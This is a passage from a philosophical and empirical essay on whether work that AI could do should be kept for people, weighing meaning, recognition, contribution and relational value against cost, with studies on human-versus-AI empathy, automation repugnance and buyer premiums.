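In both groups, a capable stranger had already done the work, so the difference suggests that a machine discourages people slightly more than another person does. But this may not be for the reason Gans gives. Participants who thought an AI had written the slogans also rated them lower and trusted their author less. If they had reasoned like the workers in his model, a weaker rival should have made their own slogans seem more needed and led them to write more. The task also took minutes, and nobody's job was at stake. Nikolova and colleagues mention another experiment, by Abel and Johnson,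 in which AI labels made people work harder on a follow-up task, although it measured effort differently.

Evidence from workplaces is mixed. SmarterArticles cites research by Milena Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev that linked industrial robots to less meaningful work in twenty European countries. The number of robots rose by an average of 389 per cent between 2005 and 2020, and an increase of that size was associated with a 3.5 per cent fall in meaningfulness. But employers had already installed these robots, so the research cannot show that merely being replaceable has any effect. SmarterArticles also describes a survey of technology workers in which those who thought AI might displace them were more prone to burnout, especially if they found their work meaningful. Fear of losing their jobs could explain this even if the work had lost none of its meaning.

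If Gans is right, job satisfaction should be lower in occupations whose tasks AI can do, whether or not employers use it. Giuntella and colleagues, whose 2025 research Nikolova and colleagues summarise, found that an occupation's exposure to AI was generally unrelated to job satisfaction. A small loss of meaning might not show up in that result, but a large and widespread one probably would. Such a loss may still come, because AI has improved a great deal since that research and many workers may not have noticed what it can do.

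### Chess after engines

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. People still study chess, play it for pleasure and compete for the world title. A player who finds a clever sacrifice is delighted, even though an engine could find it in a fraction of a second. So people can care about doing something well even when nobody needs them to do it.

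Lee Sedol, who had won eighteen world titles at Go, retired in November 2019, more than three years after losing to AlphaGo. He said that he would not be at the top even if he became the number one human player. Danaher and Nyholm begin their paper with his despair, but their own account of achievement does not justify it. His victories took as much skill and commitment after AlphaGo as before. He had lost his place as the best player of all, which very few people ever have. Most workers, like amateur Go players, have always known that thousands of people are better than they are, so a machine that outperforms them may hurt their pride less than AlphaGo hurt Lee's.

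Chess is only partly comparable to a job. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Chess players want to win within the rules, and letting an engine choose the moves would defeat the purpose. Tournaments ban engines without making anyone worse off. People do most jobs because someone wants the result, and the difficulty is a drawback. A hospital that banned a cheap and accurate translation machine, for example, would have less money for treating patients.

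Work is most like chess when people enjoy the skill for itself. Many people knit jumpers, bake bread and grow vegetables, although factories and farms supply these more cheaply, but they mostly do it unpaid and when it suits them. A clerk who enjoyed checking claim forms enough to do it for free would lose little except his wage if a machine took over. Most clerks would not do it for free, because they check forms for the pay and because somebody needs it done.

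Chess professionals can earn a living because people want to watch humans play, but hardly anyone wants to watch a clerk check forms. Chess therefore gives no reason to pay people for work that a machine could do. It does count against the claim that skill becomes worthless once a machine surpasses it. A clerk who is proud of spotting forged receipts can still be proud of it, and an employer who keeps him on for other reasons is not asking him to pretend that his skill has worth.

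## What does work give besides pay, and can it be had without a job?

If a clerk can stay proud of his skill without his job, supporters of the intrinsic-value view have to explain what else the job provides and why people can't get it elsewhere.

### Four goods besides money

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition as goods of work besides pay. They use examples to show that people can have one of these goods without the others.

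Excellence means getting good at something and producing good results, whatever other people think of them. Gheaus and Herzog's example is the young Karl Marx, who grappled with complicated ideas while lonely, unrecognised and unsure whether his work would benefit anyone. Social contribution means being useful to society, which doesn't have to take much skill. A gravedigger who works alone can see that her work matters, even if nobody praises it and she does not feel she excels at it.

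Community means doing things with other people on fairly free and equal terms. Workers who make cheap decorations can have it even though their product is trivial, especially if they can organise the work among themselves. Recognition is the regard of other people. A lonely comedian can win it without the other three goods by telling sexist jokes that he does not find very funny himself. A team of insurance brokers who replaced exploitative policies with fair ones could have the other three goods without recognition if the public still thought badly of insurers.

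Gheaus and Herzog's list includes contribution, community and recognition, which are close to three of Jahoda's latent benefits. It adds excellence but leaves out time structure and regular activity, which Jahoda thought most people struggle to provide for themselves. It is therefore easier to believe that people could get everything on Gheaus and Herzog's list without a job than everything on Jahoda's.

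Gheaus and Herzog think the distribution of these goods is a matter of justice, because most people want at least some of them as part of a good life and money cannot buy them. Jobs matter because they take up so much time. Someone who works forty hours a week and looks after two children has little time to become a good cabinetmaker, so if she excels at anything, it will probably be at work. But Gheaus and Herzog accept that shorter and more flexible hours would weaken the case for providing these goods through jobs, and that a basic income would weaken it further. Defenders of the intrinsic-value view can therefore use their list of goods, but Gheaus and Herzog do not support the claim that nothing can replace a job.

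Keeping a job does not guarantee these goods either. Gheaus and Herzog point out that the worst-paid jobs are often the least attractive in other ways too. If the clerk works alone at a screen, repeating the same few checks, his job gives him no community and little chance of excellence, and a government that pays to preserve it mostly preserves his routine and status.

Tyssedal (2023), in *Good Work*, criticises Gheaus and Herzog for underrating social contribution. Tyssedal thinks that, in most cases, people want to develop themselves through work only if they also want part of their lives to be about the good of others. On this account, contribution gives the other goods of work much of their point, which would explain why someone might choose to become an excellent nurse rather than an excellent juggler. The other goods of the clerk's work would then lose much of their point, because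 the machine leaves him little to contribute.

### Honneth on recognition

The German philosopher Axel Honneth thinks that recognition in modern societies runs largely through work. Smith explains in *Three Normative Models of Work* that Honneth distinguishes respect from esteem. Everyone is entitled to equal respect for being a person, and modern legal systems express it by giving everyone the same basic rights. Esteem depends on what a person has achieved or contributed, and people show what they can achieve mainly by producing and exchanging goods and services. Honneth thinks that people who never get esteem can suffer badly even if the law treats them as equals.

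Honneth ties respect to the worth every person has and esteem to a person's standing. He can therefore explain why a laid-off worker who knows his rights are intact may still feel that he has lost his dignity.

Societies can change what they esteem. Honneth argues that ideas of achievement are never neutral and tend to reflect the interests of powerful groups, so people whose work goes unnoticed can demand that others recognize it. A woman who has raised four children and nursed two parents may have nothing to put on a CV, and the fault lies with the convention of leaving such work out. This argument supports esteeming unpaid work as much as it supports preserving paid work.

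Honneth later gave paid work a larger role. He argued that market societies base their legitimacy on a kind of bargain, in which people earn their living by meeting each other's needs. He concluded that anyone willing to do useful work can reasonably expect a job that pays enough to live on and requires some skill and independence. Smith doubts that this bargain has much influence on real economies, since Honneth himself says it exists as a presupposition and an ideal.

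Even if Honneth is right, the bargain gives the clerk little claim to his old job, because the firm can get the same work done for a tenth of his wage. It gives him a better claim to training and to a job that people need him to do. If millions of people could not get such jobs, the bargain would have failed, and subsidising their old jobs would only hide the failure.

The American political philosopher John Rawls similarly thought that people need meaningful work to have self-respect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on work. By self-respect he meant people's belief that their plans are worth pursuing and that they can carry them out. A just society might therefore have to act as an employer of last resort. This is an argument for interesting work that uses people's abilities, so it would not justify every job a government could save.

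### Catholic teaching on work

In his 1981 encyclical *On Human Work* (*Laborem Exercens*), Pope John Paul II argued that the value of work depends mainly on the fact that a person does it, and much less on the kind of work. He pointed out that Jesus spent most of his life at a carpenter's bench. John Paul II called the worker's side of work its subjective dimension and located the dignity of work there. He allowed that people can also rate work by its objective side, which includes its products and techniques. He wrote that work is "for man" and not man "for work", in a passage excerpted in *Neither Cog, Nor Instrument*.

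If John Paul II is right, the clerk's work has dignity because a person does it, and no machine can take that away. But this does not show that anyone should pay him to keep doing it, because his hours at the hospital and looking after his own children would have the same dignity.

Both sides of the dispute over make-work can use the encyclical. Supporters can argue that even digging holes and filling them in has dignity, whatever it produces, because a person does it. But work that exists for people's sake ought to do them some good, and opponents can say that pointless digging treats the digger as if he existed for the work. The opponents' reading seems better, since John Paul II did not think the product was irrelevant. But he gave no reason to think a useful job loses its dignity when a machine could do it.

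Soon after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV connected this tradition to AI, telling the cardinals that AI raised new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour, much as the industrial revolution had in Leo XIII's time. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, deals with labour, human dignity and the concentration of technological power among a few companies, according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. Presenting the encyclical on 25 May 2026, he urged governments and technology leaders to confront AI before it weakened human relationships and critical thinking.

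### Danaher's post-work case

John Danaher agrees that excellence, contribution, community and status are good, but denies that people need jobs to get them. He defines work as performing a skill for economic reward, and argues that nothing about the reward makes work the only source of these goods. People already find them in hobbies and volunteering, and would find more if they did not have to spend so much time earning a living. He also thinks paid work has built-in faults, such as rigid hierarchies and limited autonomy, so people might lead more meaningful lives without it.

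The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh similarly remarks that if jobs were the only thing of value, people should smoke more and get fatter, since illness creates jobs (quoted in Scripter 2026, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*). Hardly anyone wants that, so people must value other things more than employment.

If work differs from a hobby only in being done for a reward, as Danaher defines it, then a hobby can offer everything else that work does. It is harder to show that people who lost their jobs would take up choirs and charity work. In Marienthal, many unemployed people gave up such activities. But they were also poor, so evidence about people who can live comfortably without working is a better test.

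Danaher himself also worries that AI could cut people off from areas of meaning outside work, especially discovery and moral action. An amateur astronomer who hopes to find a comet faces the same competition from AI as a professional. Danaher's case is strongest if machines take over jobs but not hobbies, which is unlikely.

### Is the wish to work an adaptive preference?

Many people say they would want to work even if they did not need the money. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued in 2018 that the desire for work is an adaptive preference, meaning a desire that people have because their options are limited. Almost everyone has to earn a living and children grow up expecting to have a job, so we would expect most people to learn to value employment.

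If Cholbi is right, a survey in which most people say they want to work is weak evidence that work is good for them, but it isn't evidence that work is bad for them either. People also have little choice about their native language, and few people think that loving it is a mistake. A better test is whether people still want to work after trying a good alternative. If a woman inherits enough to live on, spends two years travelling and painting, and then goes back to teaching, her wish to teach is probably not an adaptation to having no choice.

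The wish to stop working, like attachment to work, can be an adaptive preference, shaped by the limited options a person has had. A man who has packed boxes under close supervision since he was eighteen may want never to work again because he has never had a job worth keeping. So defenders of the post-work view cannot rely on people's complaints about work while dismissing their attachment to it.

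According to Scripter, Cholbi accepts that workers who lose their jobs in the near future will be seriously harmed, and wants policymakers to reduce the harm. An unmet preference can cause real suffering, however people came to have it.

### People caught in the transition

Scripter makes the most detailed case for these workers. Scripter accepts that people could in principle lead meaningful lives without paid work, and focuses on the years between the start of large-scale technological unemployment and a settled post-work society, when some people would have lost their jobs while many others still had theirs.

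One difficulty is that society would still be built around employment. Neighbours would still ask what people did for a living, and many of the unemployed would feel like failures. They would also lose the opportunities that organisations give people to do useful things on a large scale. A laid-off engineer, for example, cannot build a bridge in her spare time. Scripter takes this point from the philosophers Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf, who call these opportunities "platforms".

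The other difficulty, Scripter argues, is that people build up what matters to them over years, so they cannot simply switch to something else of equal value. If self-driving lorries suddenly replaced long-distance drivers, a man who had lived on the road for thirty years would lose a large part of who he was, and he might lack the skill or interest to enjoy other activities. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem. A "meaning whack" is Scripter's term for the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life, and a "meaning wipe" is the loss of a whole kind of source, such as an occupation. Retirement can be a whack but is not a wipe, because other people go on doing the job. A driver whose occupation disappeared would suffer both.

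The argument applies even if automation creates as many jobs as it destroys, because a new job in a distant city may be no more accessible to the driver than a hobby he dislikes. It is a good reply to the suggestion that redundant workers take up painting. But Scripter argues from theories of identity and examples, and does not measure how many people adapt or how long they take.

This argument also gives no reason to preserve jobs for people who have never held them. Scripter cites the philosopher Harvey Lederman's point that later generations who never knew work may have nothing to grieve for. So if the clerk is 58, the argument is a reason to let him stay until he retires, but not to hire a 19-year-old to replace him. A firm could automate the work as its older clerks left, which would cost much less than preserving the jobs permanently.

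Scripter thinks a basic income may be necessary but will not replace everything people lose with their jobs. Scripter is sympathetic to slowing down AI, but does not propose keeping people in jobs that machines have taken over. Slowing AI down would give people longer to adjust while their work was still useful, whereas a driver kept on in a self-driving lorry might not feel much like a driver.

### Desmond's efficiency test

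People could need to be useful to others without needing jobs. Desmond doubts that a guaranteed job would bring much self-esteem, and argues that the state could provide the same benefits more cheaply in another way. Desmond thinks a right must be efficient, meaning that no other right would deliver the same benefits at a lower cost to those who must provide them. Everyone has an interest in drinking water, for example, but nobody has a right to glacial water, because well water does as much good and costs less.

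Desmond applies the test to self-esteem, self-realisation (developing one's abilities and showing them to others) and social relations, the three benefits besides income that defenders of a right to work usually mention. In each case Desmond asks whether the benefit comes from being paid or from contributing:

- People esteem others mainly for what they contribute, and they don't esteem only paid contributions.
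- People develop their abilities by using them on something that others can judge, and a wage adds nothing to this.
- People form relationships by working alongside others, and can satisfy what the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee calls the "need to be needed" by helping them, paid or not.

If the benefits of work besides pay come entirely from contributing, a right to contribute would bring the same benefits without the cost of wages. Desmond concludes that these benefits give the state no reason to prefer a right to work, and that a basic income and a right to contribute would be better, at least if a basic income is as good a way to provide an income as guaranteed jobs.

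People without wages still need an income, and Desmond assumes that guaranteed jobs and a basic income would provide it equally well at equal cost. If so, the money spent on wages in a job guarantee already provides people's income, and Desmond cannot also count it as the cost of self-esteem.

If the clerk keeps his subsidised job, the government and the firm together pay $30,000, and the firm gets its forms checked. If he takes the cash and sits with patients instead, the government pays $30,000 and the firm pays $3,000 for the machine. That costs $3,000 more, plus the cost of organising the visits, but patients get company. This is probably a better use of the money, because a year of company for lonely patients is surely worth more than $3,000. The benefit comes from the clerk doing something more useful, not from his being unpaid. The government could pay him the $30,000 as a wage for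 sitting with the patients, at the same cost and with the same benefit to them.

The efficiency test is a good argument against preserving the clerk's old job, but it doesn't settle whether the state should pay people to do useful things or give them an income and let them volunteer. Volunteers are freer and need less supervision, but employees are more likely to turn up when it's inconvenient. If the two options cost about the same, the choice depends partly on whether being paid is worth something in itself.

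### Is pay a form of recognition?

Desmond is right that people esteem unpaid contributions, but pay may still add to that esteem. Gheaus and Herzog note that a high salary can earn a person esteem. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, whom Scripter quotes, thinks that a regular paycheck has become a sign to people that society values them.

A wage can be convincing evidence that others find a person's work useful. Caleb Althorpe and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, point out that nobody would pay for an activity unless they thought it useful. A hospital can thank volunteers it doesn't need, but if it pays someone out of its own budget, it has less to spend on other things, so it presumably wants the person there.

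Pay can be a form of recognition for ordinary employees and anyone a hospital chooses to pay. This is much less true for a clerk whose wage is mostly a government subsidy, because the subsidy shows only that the government is concerned about him. Anyone who wants to preserve automatable jobs because pay is recognition has to explain what the pay recognises.

Unpaid work can also earn more admiration than paid work. People admire volunteer lifeboat crews partly because nobody pays them. But most lifeboat volunteers also have jobs, so people can see that they are giving up free time. A man with no job and a basic income might get less credit for the same rescue. And if a hospital paid only some of the people who visit patients on a ward, the unpaid ones might reasonably wonder why nobody thought they were worth a wage. Women who do unpaid care work have long been in a similar position.

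Desmond thinks guaranteed opportunities to contribute would carry much less stigma than guaranteed jobs, because people mostly resent others for being paid for positions they did not earn. But people who volunteered in this way would also be living on money they had not earned. A basic income should be less embarrassing than a benefit for the unemployed because everyone receives it, though some neighbours would still distinguish between people who pay for it and people who live on it.

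Desmond also answers the objection that if contribution matters because it brings esteem, it might be cheaper to mislead people into thinking that worthless activities are useful. Desmond doubts that this would work, since people can usually tell whether they are helping anyone, but adds that if it did, the right might only be a right to contribute in ways that society values, whether or not they do any good. That concedes too much. The misled volunteers, like a clerk whose subsidy is secret, would lack something they want, however much everyone praised them.

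### When machines can do the volunteers' tasks

Desmond does not discuss what would happen if machines could also do what volunteers do. If a machine could keep patients company as well as the clerk and more cheaply, a hospital that had to find room for him would, like the insurance firm, be giving him something to do for his own sake. The make-work objection would then apply to his unpaid visits as much as to his job, and a right to contribute would not be worth having if there were nothing left for him to contribute.

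Althorpe and Finneron-Burns define work as activity that meets other people's needs, whether or not anyone pays for it, and ask which of its benefits would survive if machines did most of it. A basic income could replace wages. People could find excellence in sport or art, community among friends or in religious groups, and meaning in politics or philosophy. But they could not contribute to society once machines did all the work, because on this definition any activity that contributes to society is work.

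They reject the suggestion that people could contribute through games. Friends might enjoy building houses as a game, but anyone who needed a house would ask the robots for one. Taking a depressed friend to play golf helps the friend, but society does not depend on such outings the way it depends on people raising children.

Losing the chance to contribute seems a serious objection to full automation, but Althorpe and Finneron-Burns doubt that contribution would still matter so much. They argue that people value it now because they depend on one another, and that it would lose its importance for people's self-worth if machines removed that dependence. People who slowed technology down to preserve contribution might be imposing their own values on future generations who would not share them.

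Althorpe and Finneron-Burns may be right about people born into such a world, but they give little reason to be sure. They put the burden of proof on those who think contribution would still matter, and neither side has evidence from a world like that. If Brownlee is right that people have a basic need to be useful, the need could outlast the conditions that made it sensible, just as people in rich countries still crave sugar although few are short of calories.

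They welcome automation in one respect, because machines could take over many of the most dangerous jobs. They report that in the United States, Black workers are 39 per cent more likely than white workers to be injured at work, and Hispanic workers are 27 per cent more likely. Anyone who wants to save jobs for the sake of dignity has to say whether that includes the dangerous ones.

### Who would do the work that is left?

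Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect care work to remain after automation. They think machines will be able to wash and feed people, but not give children and old people the attention and love they also need. People would therefore still be able to contribute through work, but mostly by caring for others. Since women do most care work today, women could go on working in a post-work future while men enjoyed their leisure.

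Althorpe and Finneron-Burns do not believe that free time alone would change this. They cite research from the Australian Institute of Family Studies on families in which the mother was the only earner and the father stayed at home. The mothers still did 21 hours of childcare a week, and the fathers did 19. Where both parents earned, the mothers did 23 hours and the fathers 12. They conclude that lack of time is not what keeps men from doing more childcare. But time probably does make a difference, because the fathers at home did seven hours more than the employed ones, and the gap between the parents fell from eleven hours to two. The stronger evidence for their view is that mothers with full-time jobs still did more childcare than fathers without jobs.

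Althorpe and Finneron-Burns propose making everyone do a fair share of care, perhaps through a compulsory civilian service. This would spread the burden and teach boys to expect to share it. It would also give everyone a way to contribute, though not one they had chosen. The two admit that some people would get carers who were bad at the work or uninterested in it.

Reluctance is a bigger problem for supporters of compulsory care service than they allow. They think that people must do this work because machines cannot feel concern for the person they are looking after. A government can require a reluctant 20-year-old to sit beside an old man's bed every Thursday, but it cannot make him feel concern for the old man.

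## When does it matter that a human being does the work?

According to the relational-value view, in some work the person who provides the service is part of what the other person receives, so a machine that produced the same output would not provide the same service. If a friend cancels dinner and sends a robot that tells the same jokes, you have not had dinner with your friend. Similarly, a reluctant 20-year-old may visit an old man every Thursday and say all the right things, but the old man wants the company of someone who wants to be there.

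### Attention, accountability and origin

People have at least three reasons to want a human provider. One is to get attention from someone who could have withheld it. When a nurse sits down for five minutes with a frightened patient, the patient is comforted partly because she chose to stay when she could have done the minimum and moved on.

A nurse chooses whether to be kind to her patients, even though the hospital pays for her time and competence. In *Critique of Economic Reason*, the French social philosopher André Gorz (1989) pointed out that patients still feel indebted to a good doctor after paying the bill, because the doctor has taken an interest in them that money cannot buy. For Gorz, pay allows a good doctor or teacher to do the work but is not the reason they do it.

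Another reason is accountability. Lawyers can demand a judge's reasons, a higher court can overturn the sentence, and the public can blame the judge by name. A police officer who shoots someone can stand trial. A machine might make the same decisions, but nobody can punish or shame it. The company that built it could pay damages, so this reason is weaker when only money is at stake. Accountability is also a reason for a person to make the decision, but not for people to do all the preparatory work. One judge could answer for many cases that a machine had prepared, as long as the judge had time to disagree with it.

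People also care about who does the work and whether that person shares their experience. Mourners may want a priest who has lost people too and will die one day. Concert audiences want to hear a singer who might miss the high note. A father treasures a mug because his daughter made it, even if it leaks, and an exact copy would not replace it.

McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, divide the value of human work in nearly the same way. They propose asking whether a person's judgement, attention or responsibility is part of what the buyer is paying for or only incidental to it. By this test, a therapist's attention and a surgeon's responsibility for an operation are part of the purchase, while the insurance clerk's eyesight is incidental.

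### Why this is not make-work

If patients want a human nurse's attention, no machine can do her whole job as well as she does, however good it is at changing dressings. The make-work objection assumes that a machine could do the job at least as well, so it does not apply to her. Her wage pays for something that people want and could not get without her, so it is not charity. Elster thought that people get self-respect from doing something that others want done, and here others want a person to do it.

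It doesn't matter who pays for the work. Governments pay for most nursing in many countries, and nurses do not seem to feel like charity cases. By the same reasoning, if patients want a visitor who has chosen to come, a machine that kept them company more cheaply would not make the clerk's hospital visits redundant.

But the argument supports preserving work only when the people it serves care who does it. This gives the insurer a reason to keep some of its telephone staff, but not a clerk who never speaks to customers. A government cannot make checking forms relational by declaring that human contact is valuable.

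### Connective labour

In *The last human job* (2024), the sociologist Allison Pugh uses the term "connective labor" for seeing another person in a way that makes them feel understood and valued, and being valued in return. She studied this work through over 110 interviews, mostly with therapists, doctors and teachers, and 300 hours of observation in clinics, schools, therapy sessions and a robotics laboratory.

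Pugh thinks machines cannot take over this work without harming the people it serves. According to Thomé's *The Irreducible Link* (2025), Pugh argues that the work depends on body language, reading emotions, spontaneity and dealing with mistakes, since an apology can strengthen a relationship. Companies that run counselling apps hire coaches to follow a script, but the coaches end up departing from it to respond to the person they are talking to. Pugh also found that the work gives dignity to those who do it because it makes them feel useful.

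Therapists and teachers have an interest in believing that nobody can replace them, so interviews with them are better evidence of what the work means to them than of what clients need. Pugh also reports that a machine may be better for patients who are ashamed of something, because they may avoid a higher-status doctor who might judge them, and a machine will not. Thomé adds that connective labour is not always kind, since salespeople and politicians use it too.

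Keeping a human worker does not guarantee that the people served get human attention. Pugh describes clinics and schools with a strong sense of mission, where staff burn out, and profit-driven organisations that count and script each encounter. Professionals who can give people enough time often serve only those who can afford their fees. A doctor who spends a ten-minute appointment typing may give the patient little that a machine could not.

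### Do people choose a person over a better machine?

In one study from Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht's *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), 152 people imagined themselves in painful situations, such as going to tell their father how much they care about him and finding that he has died in his sleep. Each time, they chose a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", then read a consoling reply from that source. Undergraduates had written the human replies, and ChatGPT-4o had written the AI replies.

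Across four studies, people chose to hear from humans significantly more often than from an AI. But when they chose the AI, they rated its replies higher and felt more heard. One study used human replies that raters had judged highly empathetic or that trained crisis responders had written. In another, people described their own troubles.

The relational-value view predicts that people would pass over better replies to get one from a person, as they did here. But someone who picked the human deck every time never found out how good the AI's replies were, and may have expected them to be worse. Current models would probably write better replies than ChatGPT-4o did, which would make the choice a harder test of the preference.

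Studies that change only the label avoid this problem. Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) reports nine studies by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, with over 6,000 participants. Participants rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had sent them. So believing that a person is responding has some value in itself. These were single messages from strangers, and the effect might be larger or smaller with a nurse a patient sees every day.

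### Which jobs do Americans want to keep human?

In 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School published a survey in which 2,357 American adults between them rated 940 occupations. Respondents rated each occupation twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better than humans at lower cost, which is close to the definition of automatable work.

Support for automation rose from 30 per cent of occupations to 58 per cent, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Most of the resistance therefore came from doubts about AI's performance. But respondents found it morally repugnant to automate about 12 per cent of occupations, however well the AI performed.

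*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) gives scores for some occupations on a seven-point scale of repugnance:

| Job | Score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Priests and other clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Therapists for couples and families | 5.64 |
| Judges and officers in administrative hearings | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

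The five highest scores fit the three reasons well. People want attention from childcare workers and therapists, accountability from judges, and shared experience or human origin from clergy and athletes. The insurance clerk does much the same kind of work as the file clerks at the bottom.

The researchers collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation, so small differences in score mean little. People answered without having to pay for their preferences. In *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), Riley warns that they may feel less comfortable with automation once it starts happening. The survey did not ask whether they would accept automation in their own jobs.

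A government should also be wary of using such a list to decide which jobs to protect. Friis and Riley found that the occupations whose automation people resisted tended to pay more and employ disproportionately many white workers, so moral feelings about work may partly reflect the prestige of those who do it.

### What buyers pay for human work

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they were willing to pay more for creative work by humans than for AI-generated work, but saying so did not commit them to paying.

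*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured how much people would pay to play computer games designed by humans and by AI. In one of its three studies, 296 Americans designed simple games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. They then said how much of their own money, up to a dollar, they would spend to play a game they hadn't designed for at least a minute instead of a basic version. They offered an average of 47 cents for games that an AI had designed without human help and 37 cents for games that people had designed. A second study recruited 180 professionals in creative industries, and buyers in a third study also preferred the AI's games to the professionals' games.

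Telling buyers who had designed each game made almost no difference. Across all the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know the designer, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer did not help either.

This is strong evidence against a general premium for human work, since buyers spent real money and remembered who had designed the game 92.8 per cent of the time. It is weaker evidence about nursing or funerals, because buyers played the game for about a minute and had no contact with the designer. The human designers also used an AI to write the code, so none of the games was purely human work.

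Purely human origin may matter more for art. McGurk and Khachaturov cite auction experiments by Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas, in which people bid much less for artworks they believed involved even a little AI. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas reports that offering one copy of an artwork instead of many raised the value of human-made prints by 44 per cent and of AI-generated prints by 21 per cent. Imas thinks AI art feels reproducible even when only one copy exists.

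But people who want something because others cannot have it may care little about who made it. Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others could not get it. A father who values a mug because his daughter made it does not value it more because the neighbours have no mug like it. Artists can make a living from the premium for exclusivity, but it depends on their work being rare, so it would shrink if millions of people became artists.

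### When people cannot tell the difference

Buyers who can't tell whether a human made something may seem to gain nothing by paying for human work. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, buyers who did not know who had designed the games estimated a 59.3 per cent chance that a person had designed the AI's games and a 58.2 per cent chance for the human ones.

People do little better with pictures. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed an online test from 2024 in which 11,123 people judged whether humans had made each of 50 pictures. The median score was 60 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing. People were also 22.1 percentage points more likely to think that a human had made a picture if it was their favourite, and this pattern held for every picture. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent of favourites were AI-generated. The participants came to the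 test through a blog and were not a representative sample.

These results show that people who dislike AI art can love an AI-generated picture, but not that people are wrong to care who made it. A widow who keeps her husband's last letter would be distressed to learn that it was a forgery, even if she could never have told the difference. She wants a letter that he wrote, just as the clerk wants a job that is really needed.

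The objection is mainly a practical one about fraud. If sellers can pass off machine-made goods as handmade, buyers will stop paying extra and honest craftspeople will lose their living. McGurk and Khachaturov want certificates that record what a person contributed, but they warn that checking those contributions could turn into surveillance of workers. The problem is worst for pictures, text and voices that reach people through a screen. In-person work such as nursing doesn't need certificates, because patients can see that the nurse is there.

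### Will people stop minding?

People might come to accept machines as priests and nurses once they got used to them. Callers once relied on switchboard operators to connect them, and few people now miss having a human do it.

Some of the resistance looks firmer than that. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes research that surveyed representative samples of Americans and found that most opponents of AI said they would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. But people are poor judges of how their views will change, and some of these opponents probably already use AI without noticing.

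If patients stopped caring whether a person looked after them, the relational reason for keeping nurses would disappear, and paying nurses to stay for their own benefit could become make-work. This is uncomfortable, but it follows from basing the case for human nurses on what patients want. The accountability argument for human judges depends less on people's preferences. Even if most people got used to machines passing sentence, a prisoner who thought the sentence unjust would still have a reason to want a person who could answer for it.

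### Are there enough of these jobs?

Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy in which human involvement is part of the value of what people buy. It includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare, hospitality, live performance and crafts. Imas argues that this sector will grow because automation makes other goods cheaper, leaving people more money to spend on human services.

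About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. As food got cheaper, people spent more of their income on manufactured goods and then on services. Imas cites research by Diego Comin and colleagues, who attribute over three-quarters of such shifts to people getting richer. Rich households also spend disproportionately on things like restaurants, entertainment and education.

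The economist Philip Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share they spend on performers is about zero, presumably because inventors kept giving them new things to buy. Trammell expects AI to speed up the invention of such things.

Trammell's example may exaggerate the problem, because one recording can entertain millions of people, whereas a nurse can sit with only one patient at a time. But the general point is good, since we cannot infer from what billionaires buy today what ordinary people will buy once new products exist. Imas claims only that the sector will remain substantial, and accepts that workers' share of total income may fall.

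Imas estimates that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans, but that number presumably includes workers whom customers never meet, such as hospital billing clerks and hotel laundry workers. The people who do the relational work may not gain much. McGurk and Khachaturov note that women, migrants and people on low incomes do much of the care work, and that platforms or employers may keep any premium that clients pay.

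### Servants

Gorz thought that an economy of personal services would be a step backwards even if it employed everyone. In his account, automation benefits people who keep secure, well-paid jobs, and they buy free time by paying people displaced by automation to clean their houses and deliver their hot croissants. Gorz saw this as the return of a servant class, though politicians call it job creation. Domestic and personal servants made up 14 per cent of Britain's working population between 1851 and 1911.

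Gorz objected to only some services. A plumber can mend in an hour what would take the customer all day, so hiring one saves time overall. A cleaner who works for a healthy client spends two hours to save the client two. Gorz's clearest example is the shoeshiner, whose customer could have polished the shoes himself in less time than he spends sitting there. In Gorz's view, the customer is paying for the pleasure of having someone serve him.

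However, whether work saves time is not a good test of whether it is servile. Suppose a retired teacher with good eyesight pays a student to read novels to her because she likes the company. This saves nobody any time, but the student is not necessarily her servant.

What the client is paying for matters more. *Human or Robot?* (2025) reports that customers prefer human service to robots because they want to feel superior to whoever serves them, and a robot cannot satisfy that wish. This is a real demand for a human being, so a job that meets it is not make-work. But giving clients someone to look down on is a bad reason to preserve a job in the name of dignity.

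It also matters who sets the terms. Gorz contrasts a physiotherapist, who decides on the treatment and keeps to professional limits, with a prostitute, who must do what the client wants without asking for a reason. Most care work falls somewhere between the two. Suppose an agency sends a carer to an old woman's house and dismisses any carer whose client ratings fall below 4.5 stars. He has to laugh at her insults and pretend to be fond of her. If a council employed him on a fixed salary, he could tell her that he will help her wash but will not put up with abuse. Only the agency job is servile, even if the tasks and pay are the same in both.

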